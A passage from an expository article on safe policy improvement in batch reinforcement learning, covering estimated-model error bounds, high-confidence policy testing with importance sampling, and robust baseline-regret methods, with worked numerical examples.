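# Safety guarantees for batch reinforcement learning when transitions and rewards are estimated with error

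## Learning from a fixed dataset, and where the errors come from

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the results of actions. Usually the program tries an action, observes the result and adjusts. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions. It has to compute a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results.

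People use batch reinforcement learning where experiments are slow, costly or dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes a hospital, an investor or a company that has logged data under its current strategy and will not deploy an untested replacement without some assurance about how it will perform. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) adds the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to show, so a bad policy could stay in use for a long time.

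In all these cases some policy, called the baseline, is already in use, and in most of the research it also collected the data. A new policy is only worth having if it does at least as well. But every estimate from a finite dataset has some error, and an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest estimated return tends to choose one whose return is overestimated. One family of methods keeps the new policy close to the baseline wherever there is little data. These methods come with a theorem that, with high probability, the new policy earns at least as much as the baseline, or only slightly less, though the usefulness of this guarantee depends on how the theorem defines its terms.

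### States, actions, rewards and the estimated model

The standard description of the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the decision maker is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an energy-trading problem that Petrik and colleagues use, the state records a battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price level. The action is the amount of energy to buy or sell, and the reward is the profit or loss on the trade.

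A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each action. Following it produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward, and a policy's performance $\rho(\pi, M)$ is its expected return in the decision process $M$ from the starting state. If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, no return can exceed $R_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is $20\,R_{\max}$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which people often read as a planning horizon (here about 20 steps), appears repeatedly in the error bounds.

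In batch reinforcement learning, the true process $M^*$ is unknown. The dataset is a list of records, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The count $N(s,a)$ is the number of records with action $a$ in state $s$. The obvious estimate of $P(s'|s,a)$ is the fraction of those records that ended in $s'$, and the obvious estimate of the reward is the average reward in those records. These estimates form the estimated model $\hat M$, which statisticians would call the maximum-likelihood decision process.

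The simplest algorithm, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, computes the best policy in $\hat M$ as if $\hat M$ were correct, so errors in $\hat M$ carry over to the policy. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions directly without building a model, has the same problem because it arrives at the same policy if it replays the finite dataset until it converges.

### Three actions and a hundred visits

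A single state is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions, each of which either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), and the dataset contains 100 visits to this state.

| Action | Baseline probability | True success rate | Times taken | Successes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.6 | 37 | 22 | 0.59 |
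| C | 0.03 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The baseline succeeds with probability $0.60 \times 0.5 + 0.37 \times 0.6 + 0.03 \times 0.4 = 0.534$. A greedy learner always picks C, which has the highest estimate in the last column. Its success rate is 0.4, which is worse than the baseline's. It should have picked B, whose estimate from the same dataset is almost exactly right.

This takes no unusual bad luck. The probability that C succeeds at least twice in three tries is

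$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352 ,$$

so in more than a third of such datasets C looks better than B really is. If the baseline had tried C as often as B, 37 times, the chance of an estimate above 0.6 would have been about 0.005.

Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the estimate for C averages 0.4 over many datasets. The bias enters when the learner takes the maximum. An action that the baseline tried three times can only show a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the learner acts on the high estimates and ignores the low ones. A realistic problem has hundreds or thousands of state-action pairs, many with tiny counts, and a greedy learner can make this mistake at each one. The dataset also holds the least evidence about the actions that the baseline rarely takes, and sometimes it takes them rarely because its designer had good reason to think them poor.

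### How far the estimated model can be from the truth

To avoid the trap, an algorithm needs to know how large the error at each state-action pair could be. The error function $e(s,a)$ is an upper bound on it. For transitions, Petrik and colleagues measure error by the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities over all next states:

$$\|P^*(\cdot|s,a) - \hat P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 = \sum_{s'} |P^*(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)| .$$

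It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no next state in common.

They take the size of the error from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003. For $N$ independent samples of one state-action pair,

$$\Pr\big(\|P^* - \hat P\|_1 \ge \epsilon\big) \;\le\; (2^{|S|} - 2)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{N\epsilon^2}{2}\right) .$$

The exponential makes large errors very unlikely as the count grows. The factor in front is the number of groups of next states whose estimated probability can be wrong. If the $\ell_1$ distance is $\epsilon$, the probability of some group is off by $\epsilon/2$. There are $2^{|S|}$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all states always have probabilities 0 and 1, so they can't be off. The inequality adds up the chance of an error over the remaining $2^{|S|}-2$ groups.

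A guarantee has to cover every state-action pair at once, so the allowed failure probability $\delta$ has to stretch over $|S||A|$ of them. Giving each pair a share $\delta/(|S||A|)$ and solving for $\epsilon$ yields the error function

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \log \frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} .$$

The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times the data. The $2^{|S|}$ is inside a logarithm, so it contributes a term proportional to the number of states, which is one reason the bounds require so much data.

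Petrik and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, while Laroche and colleagues estimate them too. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for bounding the error in an average of bounded rewards. If the rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the probability that the average of $N$ of them is off by $\epsilon R_{\max}$ or more is at most $2\exp(-N\epsilon^2/2)$. The exponent is the same as for transitions, so one function can be used to bound both errors. Laroche and colleagues put an extra 2 inside the logarithm, which leaves half of $\delta$ for the transitions and half for the rewards. The resulting $e(s,a)$ bounds the transition error, and $e(s,a)R_{\max}$ bounds the reward error.

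In the three-action example only the success rates are unknown, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The margins that hold for all three estimates at once with probability 0.95 are 0.20 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.89 for C. The interval for C is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, so the three tries put no usable limit on its true rate. The greedy learner did not account for this uncertainty. The intervals for A (0.30 to 0.70) and B (0.34 to 0.85) also overlap heavily, so a learner that required these margins could not justify moving from A to B either, although that would have been the right move. Requiring such margins can therefore rule out a good change even when the counts look respectable.

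All decision processes that stay within the error function at every state-action pair make up the plausible set, which different papers call the uncertainty set, the ambiguity set or the set of admissible models:

$$\Xi = \big\{ M : \|P(\cdot|s,a) - \hat P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 \le e(s,a),\; |R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)| \le e(s,a) R_{\max} \text{ for all } s,a \big\} .$$

By construction, the true environment lies in $\Xi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Almost every guarantee in this field uses that fact in the same way. If a policy has some property in every environment in $\Xi$, then it has that property in the true environment with probability at least $1-\delta$.

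This step assumes that the samples for each state-action pair are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the recorded state contains everything that influences what happens next. Neither assumption can be verified mathematically. Hoeffding's inequality also covers only noise in the rewards, so if the recorded reward systematically measures the wrong thing, more data will make the estimate converge on the wrong value.

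The plausible set can also be much larger than necessary, because it allows the worst case for every state-action pair at once, in whatever direction lowers the return most. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. One action leads to one of three end states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and estimated probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The expected reward is about 0.19. Taking the worst case over an $\ell_1$ plausible set with 80% confidence guarantees only 0.025, while directly calculating the value that the action reaches with 80% probability gives 0.17. Nearly all of the pessimism therefore comes from the shape of the set rather than the evidence. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion on almost the same example in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust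 MDPs*. They made the set narrower in the direction that affects the return, which raised the guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16 with hardly any change in the set's volume.

### From an error in the model to an error in value

An error function bounds the model's error at a single step. Safety depends on the error in the predicted return, which is much harder to handle in multi-step problems than in the three-action example. Petrik and colleagues derive the connection between these errors in two lemmas.

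Fix a policy, and let $v_1$ be its value function under transitions $P_1$ and rewards $r_1$, and $v_2$ its value function under $P_2$ and $r_2$. Think of the first pair as the truth and the second as the estimate. A value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so $v_1 = r_1 + \gamma P_1 v_1$ and $v_2 = r_2 + \gamma P_2 v_2$. Write $d = v_1 - v_2$ for the difference between the two values. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding and subtracting $\gamma P_1 v_2$, gives

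$$d = b + \gamma P_1 d , \qquad \text{where } b = \gamma (P_1 - P_2) v_2 + (r_1 - r_2) .$$

The unknown $d$ appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left leaves

$$d = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}\, b .$$

The vector $b$ holds the one-step error, which is the reward error plus the error from valuing the next state with the wrong probabilities. The matrix in front of $b$ equals $I + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_1^2 + \dots$ and adds up these errors along the path the policy actually follows.

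The last step is to bound the transition part of $b$. Hölder's inequality bounds it in each state by the $\ell_1$ distance between the two distributions times the largest value $v_2$ can take. This product is at most $e(s) \cdot R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $e(s)$ is the error under the policy in state $s$. This completes the proof of Lemma 10.

The square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from these two places. One factor enters because a single wrong transition can put the process in a state whose entire future is worth up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ more or less than expected. Another enters because there is a chance of such a mistake at every step, and the discounted number of steps is again $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\epsilon$ is the largest transition error anywhere and the rewards are exact,

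$$|v_1 - v_2| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \epsilon .$$

A reward error changes the estimated reward for a step but not the states that follow, so it is multiplied by only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards are measured in units of $R_{\max}$, a reward error is multiplied by 20 and a transition error by 380.

Lemma 11 applies this to the plausible set. The truth and any other member of the set are each within $e$ of the estimated model, so they are within $2e$ of each other, and for any policy $\pi$ and any plausible $\xi$

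$$|\rho(\pi, P^*) - \rho(\pi, \xi)| \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; p_0^{\top} (I - \gamma P^*_\pi)^{-1} e_\pi ,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $e_\pi$ lists the errors for the actions that $\pi$ takes. The matrix again supplies the second $1/(1-\gamma)$. It also weights each state by how often the policy visits it, which means that a large error in a state the policy never reaches does no harm. A policy that keeps to well-recorded states and actions has a small error bound even when most of the model is poor.

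A small example shows that the square is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose that a policy receives a reward of $R_{\max}$ at every step in a good state, but at each step has a 1% chance of moving permanently to a bad state, where the reward is $-R_{\max}$ per step. If the dataset contains no such move, the estimated model gives it zero probability, and the $\ell_1$ error is only 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the estimated value is $20\,R_{\max}$ and the true value is $13.6\,R_{\max}$. The gap is $6.4\,R_{\max}$, close to the bound of $7.6\,R_{\max}$.

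If the chance of falling is 5%, the gap is 19.5 and the bound is 38. The bound has become loose because it adds a new error for every later step, including the steps after the fall, when no further error is possible. Two values in this setting can never differ by more than $40\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative once the $\ell_1$ error passes about 0.105. Lobel and Parr (2024) address this weakness in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, where "simulation lemma" means a result that bounds value error in terms of model error. They trace the looseness of existing versions to how those versions treat compounding probability errors, and they prove a tight bound that grows sublinearly with the transition error. This helps most when errors are large. For small errors the squared horizon remains, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator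 Learning* (2026) cites the result as a sign that further progress has to come from changing what the algorithm optimises, because a sharper analysis of the same quantity could add little.

One version of the lemma points toward such a change. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the original to Kearns and Singh in 2002, then gives a second form that replaces the largest model error anywhere with the error under the data distribution. That error is much easier to keep small, but the bound gains a term for how far the new policy diverges from the policy that collected the data. This is the formal case for staying near the baseline, since the model is most accurate where the baseline has been, and less data supports its predictions as the new policy moves away.

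### What counts as a safe improvement

The guarantee itself can now be written down. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement over a baseline $\pi_b$ if the policy $\pi$ that it returns satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\, \rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The tolerated loss $\zeta$ is the amount by which the new policy may fall short of the baseline, in the same units as the return. The failure probability $\delta$ is how often it may fall short by more than that. Both must be small for the guarantee to be useful. In the three-action example, $\zeta = 0.05$ requires a success rate of at least 0.484, which rules out the switch to C. With $\zeta = 0.134$, the requirement drops to 0.4, the rate of the worst action, so every policy qualifies. The failure probability limits only how often larger losses occur, not their size, so at $\delta = 0.05$ one dataset in twenty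 may produce a policy that is worse than the baseline by any amount.

The idea of asking for a return that holds with a stated probability goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, who started from the observation that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because the parameters of the model are estimates. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that it reaches with probability at least $1-\delta$:

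$$\max_{\pi}\, \max_{y}\; \big\{\, y : \Pr[\rho(\pi, M) \ge y] \ge 1-\delta \,\big\} .$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ this criterion optimises the median return, and as $\delta$ approaches 0 it optimises the worst case. Delage and Mannor also showed that solving it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays feasible as the problem grows. The usual substitute is to optimise the worst case over a set of plausible environments. Laroche and colleagues adapt the criterion to a baseline by replacing the fixed target $y$ with $\rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta$, so that the new policy's return should be at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's in the same environment.

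The formula does not specify whether the probability is over environments or datasets. In the Bayesian interpretation, the dataset is fixed and the environment is uncertain. One updates a prior distribution over possible environments with the data, then computes the posterior probability that the policy does well enough. The frequentist interpretation treats the environment as fixed and the dataset as random, so the probability is how often the whole procedure, from collecting the data to computing the policy, would produce a policy that does well enough if one repeated it.

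The two readings can give quite different numbers for the same decision. One example is the rule "switch to C if it succeeds at least twice in three tries", where the baseline's true success rate is 0.534. On the frequentist reading, the rule fails in 35.2% of datasets, because C is worse than the baseline and that share of datasets triggers the switch. If C's true rate were 0.6, the rule would never fail. On the Bayesian reading, with a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, two successes in three tries leave a 36.5% probability that C is worse than the baseline, whatever C's true rate is. The two percentages are close only by coincidence.

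Behzadian and colleagues note that a frequentist guarantee needs no prior but may need an excessive amount of data. In experiments with ordinary $\ell_1$ plausible sets and $\delta = 0.05$, they measured how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return in the nominal model. On RiverSwim, a six-state benchmark, the shortfall was 60% with Bayesian sets and 80% with frequentist ones. On a ten-state machine-repair problem, it was 156% with Bayesian sets and 583% with frequentist ones. A shortfall above 100% of a positive return means that the guaranteed return is negative. On a pole-balancing task, the difference was negligible (77% and 78%). Bayesian sets therefore often give a stronger guarantee, but its reliability depends on the prior.

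Researchers in this area are not always careful about which kind of guarantee they prove. Laroche and colleagues write their criterion with a posterior distribution and describe their bounds as Bayesian. Their proof, however, follows Petrik and colleagues in using the Weissman inequality, which concerns random datasets from a fixed environment. The proof therefore supports a statement about repeated datasets, but not the conclusion that a particular policy, computed from a particular dataset, is safe with probability $1-\delta$.

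"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true expected return is no worse than the baseline's. Laroche and colleagues note that the word is overloaded in reinforcement learning, where it can also refer to whether people can interrupt a system or to how it explores a hazardous environment. Under the narrow definition, a policy that is as dangerous as a dangerous baseline can still count as safe. Because expected return is an average over possible outcomes, so can a policy that usually earns a little more than the baseline but occasionally causes a disaster, as long as its average is no lower. Lobo and colleagues likewise distinguish uncertainty about the model, which the percentile criterion addresses, from the randomness that remains in the system even when the model is exactly right.

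## Testing a candidate policy before accepting it: high-confidence policy improvement

Guarantees based on an estimated model become weak when there are many states or the horizon is long. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, get around this by estimating a new policy's performance without a model, directly from the returns recorded under the old policy. They accept the new policy only if a statistical test indicates that it is good enough.

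The user chooses a required performance $\rho_-$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "no solution found", in which case the baseline stays in use. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{the algorithm returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \rho(\pi, M^*) < \rho_-\big] \le \delta .$$

This is safe policy improvement when $\rho_- = \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta$. But nobody knows the baseline's performance exactly, and Thomas and colleagues set $\rho_-$ to an estimate of it in their experiments. If the estimate is 0.02 too low, a policy that is 0.02 worse than the baseline meets the requirement.

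This frequentist guarantee limits how often the algorithm accepts a bad policy across all datasets, including those for which it returns nothing. With $\delta = 0.05$, it accepts a bad policy for at most 5% of datasets, but more than 5% of the policies it accepts may be bad. If the search only ever proposed bad policies, every accepted policy would be bad.

### Splitting the data and choosing a candidate

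The dataset consists of trajectories, each a record of one episode from start to finish, labelled with the policy that generated it. The algorithm puts a fifth of them in a training set and the rest in a test set. It needs the split because testing many policies on the same data raises the chance of accepting a bad one. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and a search over thousands of policies is likely to find one that passes by luck. The algorithm therefore uses the training set to choose one candidate, then tests it once on the test set.

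Any batch reinforcement learning method could supply the candidate, but Thomas and colleagues look for one that is likely to pass. For each policy in the search, they use the training data to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches $\rho_-$, they take the one with the highest estimated performance. If none does, they take the one with the highest predicted bound.

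With few trajectories this search overfits, and the candidate looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. The remedy is to search only among mixtures of a policy $\pi$ and the baseline:

$$\mu_\alpha(a|s) = \alpha\, \pi(a|s) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_b(a|s) .$$

If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever $\pi$ is. The algorithm picks $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising on most of the training set and checking the result on the rest. The same $\alpha$ applies to every state, so the method restricts changes as tightly in a state with thousands of visits as in a state with three.

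### Reweighting the recorded returns

The test set contains returns that the baseline earned, and the algorithm has to work out what the candidate would have earned. It does this by importance sampling. For a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps with return $R(\tau)$, the importance-weighted return is

$$X = R(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)} .$$

The product is the importance weight, which measures how much more likely the trajectory is under the candidate than under the baseline. The transition probabilities appear in both likelihoods and cancel, so the method doesn't need to estimate them. The expected value of $X$ over trajectories from the baseline equals the candidate's performance.

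This holds as long as the baseline sometimes takes each action that the candidate takes. If it never takes one of them, the data contain no trajectories with that action, and the average of $X$ leaves out their returns. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so leaving a trajectory out amounts to giving it a return of 0, the worst possible. A companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), proves that a lower bound computed this way remains valid, so an untried action can only make the test stricter.

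### Exact and approximate bounds

The average of $X$ only estimates its expected value, so the test needs a lower confidence bound on the expected value. Hoeffding's inequality gives one by subtracting a margin from the average, but the margin scales with the largest value that $X$ could take. Thomas and colleagues show how loose this makes the bound on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 100,000 trajectories, the average of $X$ was 0.191 and the largest observed value was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, although the expected value has to lie between 0 and 1.

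Their solution is to cap each value at a threshold $c$. With $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, average $\bar Y$ and sample variance $V$, the bound from $n$ trajectories is

$$\bar Y - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. A small $c$ lowers the average a lot and a large $c$ increases the penalty, so the algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose $c$. On the mountain-car data, the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

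This concentration inequality is exact, meaning it holds for any number of trajectories as long as the assumptions about the data hold. Thomas and colleagues also use two approximate bounds. Student's t-test treats the average of $X$ as normally distributed, which becomes accurate only as the number of trajectories grows. The bootstrap resamples the observed values with replacement to create 2,000 artificial datasets, then sets the bound from the spread of their averages, with a correction for skew. With either method, the real failure rate can exceed $\delta$, and Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

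In the three-action example, the exact bound needs far more data than the t-test to accept a better policy. Suppose the candidate always takes B and has to match the baseline's success rate of 0.534. Each record of B gets a weight of $1/0.37 = 2.7$ and every other record gets 0. With 80 of the 100 visits in the test set, the exact bound is typically just below zero, so the algorithm keeps the baseline. The bound typically reaches 0.534 only at about 2,800 test visits, while the t-test needs about 780. A candidate that always takes C fails under both bounds, even if all three tries of C succeed. The test therefore prevents the greedy learner's mistake, but it also rejects B, the better action, until there is much more data.

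Thomas and colleagues tested the reliability of the approximate bounds by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed gamma distribution, using 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The exact bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was low with small samples and approached the permitted 5% with larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. They chose this distribution because its upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but the test is mild, since the largest of 100,000 draws would be roughly 7 times the mean, whereas the largest value in the mountain-car data was over 1,600 times the mean.

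### Results in experiments

The main experiments used $\delta = 0.05$. On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues ran the method 100 times at each of several dataset sizes. With 50 trajectories, the exact bound never led to a change of policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search was restricted to mixtures. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

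*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also tests a repeated version of the method, called Daedalus, which deploys each accepted policy if it looks better than the earlier ones, collects more data with it and searches again. The experiments used a 4 × 4 grid, mountain car and an advertising problem built from a large company's data. With the bootstrap, the method found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car and never on the other two problems. The advertising result is weak evidence because there were only ten runs. If each run had a 5% chance of an error, all ten would still be error-free about 60% of the time.

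The theorem also does not cover reusing old test trajectories after accepting a policy, which these runs did to save data. Those trajectories had already influenced which policy collected the next batch, so with this reuse even the exact bound guarantees safety only up to the first change of policy.

Without the reuse, the guarantee holds for each round separately, and the risk accumulates over rounds. The original paper puts the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after twenty, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

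The companion paper gives a better idea of how much data a realistic problem takes. It uses an advertising simulator fitted to a company's website, with 20 decisions per visitor and a click on about 0.38% of them. A new policy raised the expected clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086, or about 12%. It took 2 million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better than the old one at all, and the lower bound on its expected clicks per visitor was then 0.077. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many trajectories, but a hospital can't.

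### What the test assumes

Calculating the importance weights requires the probability that the baseline would take each recorded action. Software that randomises its choices can log these probabilities, but for a doctor's decisions they have to be estimated, and the estimation errors multiply across steps. If the true probability of an action is 0.12 and the estimate is 0.10, each step where the action occurs inflates the weight by 20%. After ten such steps, the weight is about six times its correct value.

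This guarantee needs bounded returns and an environment that does not change, as do the guarantees based on an estimated model. Unlike them, it still holds when the recorded state leaves out something that affects the outcome, as long as both policies act only on recorded information.

The bounds also assume that trajectories are independent. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, point out that this assumption can fail in diabetes treatment if each day counts as an episode, because a patient's blood sugar in the morning depends on the evening before. Treating all of a patient's days as one episode solves that problem but produces much longer episodes, on which importance sampling works poorly.

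### How the weights grow with the number of steps

Suppose the baseline takes one of two actions with probability 0.1 at each step, and the candidate takes it with probability 0.9. Each time the action appears, it multiplies the trajectory's importance weight by 9, so a trajectory with the action at all ten steps has a weight of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The candidate produces this trajectory in 35% of its episodes, but the baseline produces it only once in 10 billion. A dataset of a million baseline trajectories will almost certainly contain no example of it.

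The variance of the weight in this example is about 1.2 billion. If every trajectory had a return of 1, the average of $X$ over a million trajectories would have a standard error of 35 around a true value of 1. Most datasets would give an average far below 1 because they would be missing the few trajectories with enormous weights. The exact test would then keep the baseline almost regardless of how good the candidate is.

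Mixing the candidate with the baseline greatly reduces the variance. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the mixture takes the action with probability 0.18, so the largest weight over ten steps is $1.8^{10}$, or 357, and the variance is about 1. Ten thousand trajectories would then give a standard error of 0.01. But the mixture follows the candidate's rule only a tenth of the time, so it loses most of the possible improvement. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the variance to about 27,000.

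Guo and colleagues prove that this growth can be exponential. In their example, a baseline chooses between two actions at random for $H$ steps and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the first action every time. The candidate always picks the first action. One trajectory in $2^H$ matches the candidate and has weight $2^H$, so the variance of the estimate from $n$ trajectories is $(2^H - 1)/n$. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 100,000 trajectories for ten steps and 105 million for twenty. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce variance, doesn't remove the problem. In this example it returns 0 until a matching trajectory appears, which also takes on the order of $2^H$ trajectories.

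The result is a worst case, and a candidate that differs from the baseline at only a few steps has much smaller weights. Guo and colleagues use this to shorten the effective horizon. If both policies choose among fixed routines of at least $J$ steps, and the candidate changes only which routines it chooses, the worst case falls from $2^H$ to $2^{H/J}$. With 20 steps and routines of 5 steps, it falls from about a million to 16. In a simulated taxi problem, multi-step routines reduced the mean squared error by about a factor of ten. This only helps where such routines already exist and the user is willing to leave them unchanged.

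### Newer tests and tighter bounds

Recent work has improved other parts of the method, mostly for problems with a single decision per episode. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids splitting the data. It adds random noise when selecting a shortlist of policies, so that no single record has much influence. It then tests the shortlist on the whole dataset, with a stricter error level to account for using the data twice. It also bounds the difference between the new policy and the baseline directly, which removes the need to guess $\rho_-$.

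Cho and colleagues tested their method on 2,949 policies for deciding which users of an app should receive text messages. With 12,000 observations and exact bounds, it found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs. The alternatives, which included an adapted version of the test by Thomas and colleagues, did so in at most 34%. The advantage depends on the signal being weak. In a synthetic problem with 2,500 policies and a stronger signal, their method found an acceptable policy in 20% of runs, while a data split that used a quarter of the data for selection did so in 51%.

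In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the need for recorded action probabilities when a language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A company that uses such a model through an online interface often can't see the probability of an answer. But an answer's weight depends only on how its score ranks among the model's other answers, and fresh samples are enough to estimate that rank. The weight also never exceeds $N$, because the whole answer counts as one decision. They choose the $N$ with the largest lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, and keep $N = 1$ if no bound is positive. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for a finite dataset.

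*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses lower bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so a user can retest the same policy as data arrive without adding to the failure probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which comes from research on the inner workings of neural networks, uses bounds that adapt to the observed variance and can be much tighter than Hoeffding's when that variance is small. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that some of the newer methods don't need a known limit on the importance weights, though large weights remain a difficulty. A tighter bound cannot make up for missing trajectories. In Guo and colleagues' 20-step example, a dataset of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing the one sequence that earns a reward, and without that sequence the data contain no evidence that the candidate is any good.

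## Guarding against every plausible model: robust baseline regret

The importance-sampling test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, and it uses only complete trajectories that the new policy could have produced. An estimated model can join the beginning of one record to the end of another if both pass through the same state, and its error function gives the model's accuracy for each state-action pair. Petrik and colleagues use this to look for a policy that departs from the baseline only where the model is accurate enough. They get their guarantee by requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline in every model in the plausible set.

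### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of possible models. The standard problem, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces, is to find the policy with the best worst case over the plausible set:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \rho(\pi, \xi) .$$

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the decision maker chooses the policy and an opponent called nature then chooses the model that is worst for it. The game is easy to solve when the set is rectangular, which means that nature can choose the transition probabilities of each state-action pair independently of all the others. The value of a state then follows from the values of the next states, as in an ordinary decision process:

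$$v(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \,:\, \|p - \hat P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 \le e(s,a)} \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big) .$$

The inner minimum is easy to compute. The worst-case model moves up to $e(s,a)/2$ of probability from the best next states to the worst one. In the three-outcome example from Lobo and colleagues, the permitted $\ell_1$ error is 0.277, so the probability of the outcome worth −1 can rise from about 0.04 to 0.18, which explains the low guarantee of 0.025.

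If the true model lies in the plausible set, a policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its true return, and its best-case return is an upper bound. The ordinary robust test computes the policy with the highest worst-case return and accepts it only if that return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. Otherwise it keeps the baseline. These bounds make an accepted policy safe, because its true return must exceed the baseline's.

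This test is flawed because it can compare the new policy's worst case under one model with the baseline's best case under another, although both policies would run in the same environment. In the three-action example, always taking B has a worst-case success rate of 0.34, while the baseline's best case is 0.76. The baseline's own worst case is 0.31, so it would fail the test against itself.

### Comparing both policies under the same model

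Petrik and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case difference between the two returns, with both policies evaluated in the same model:

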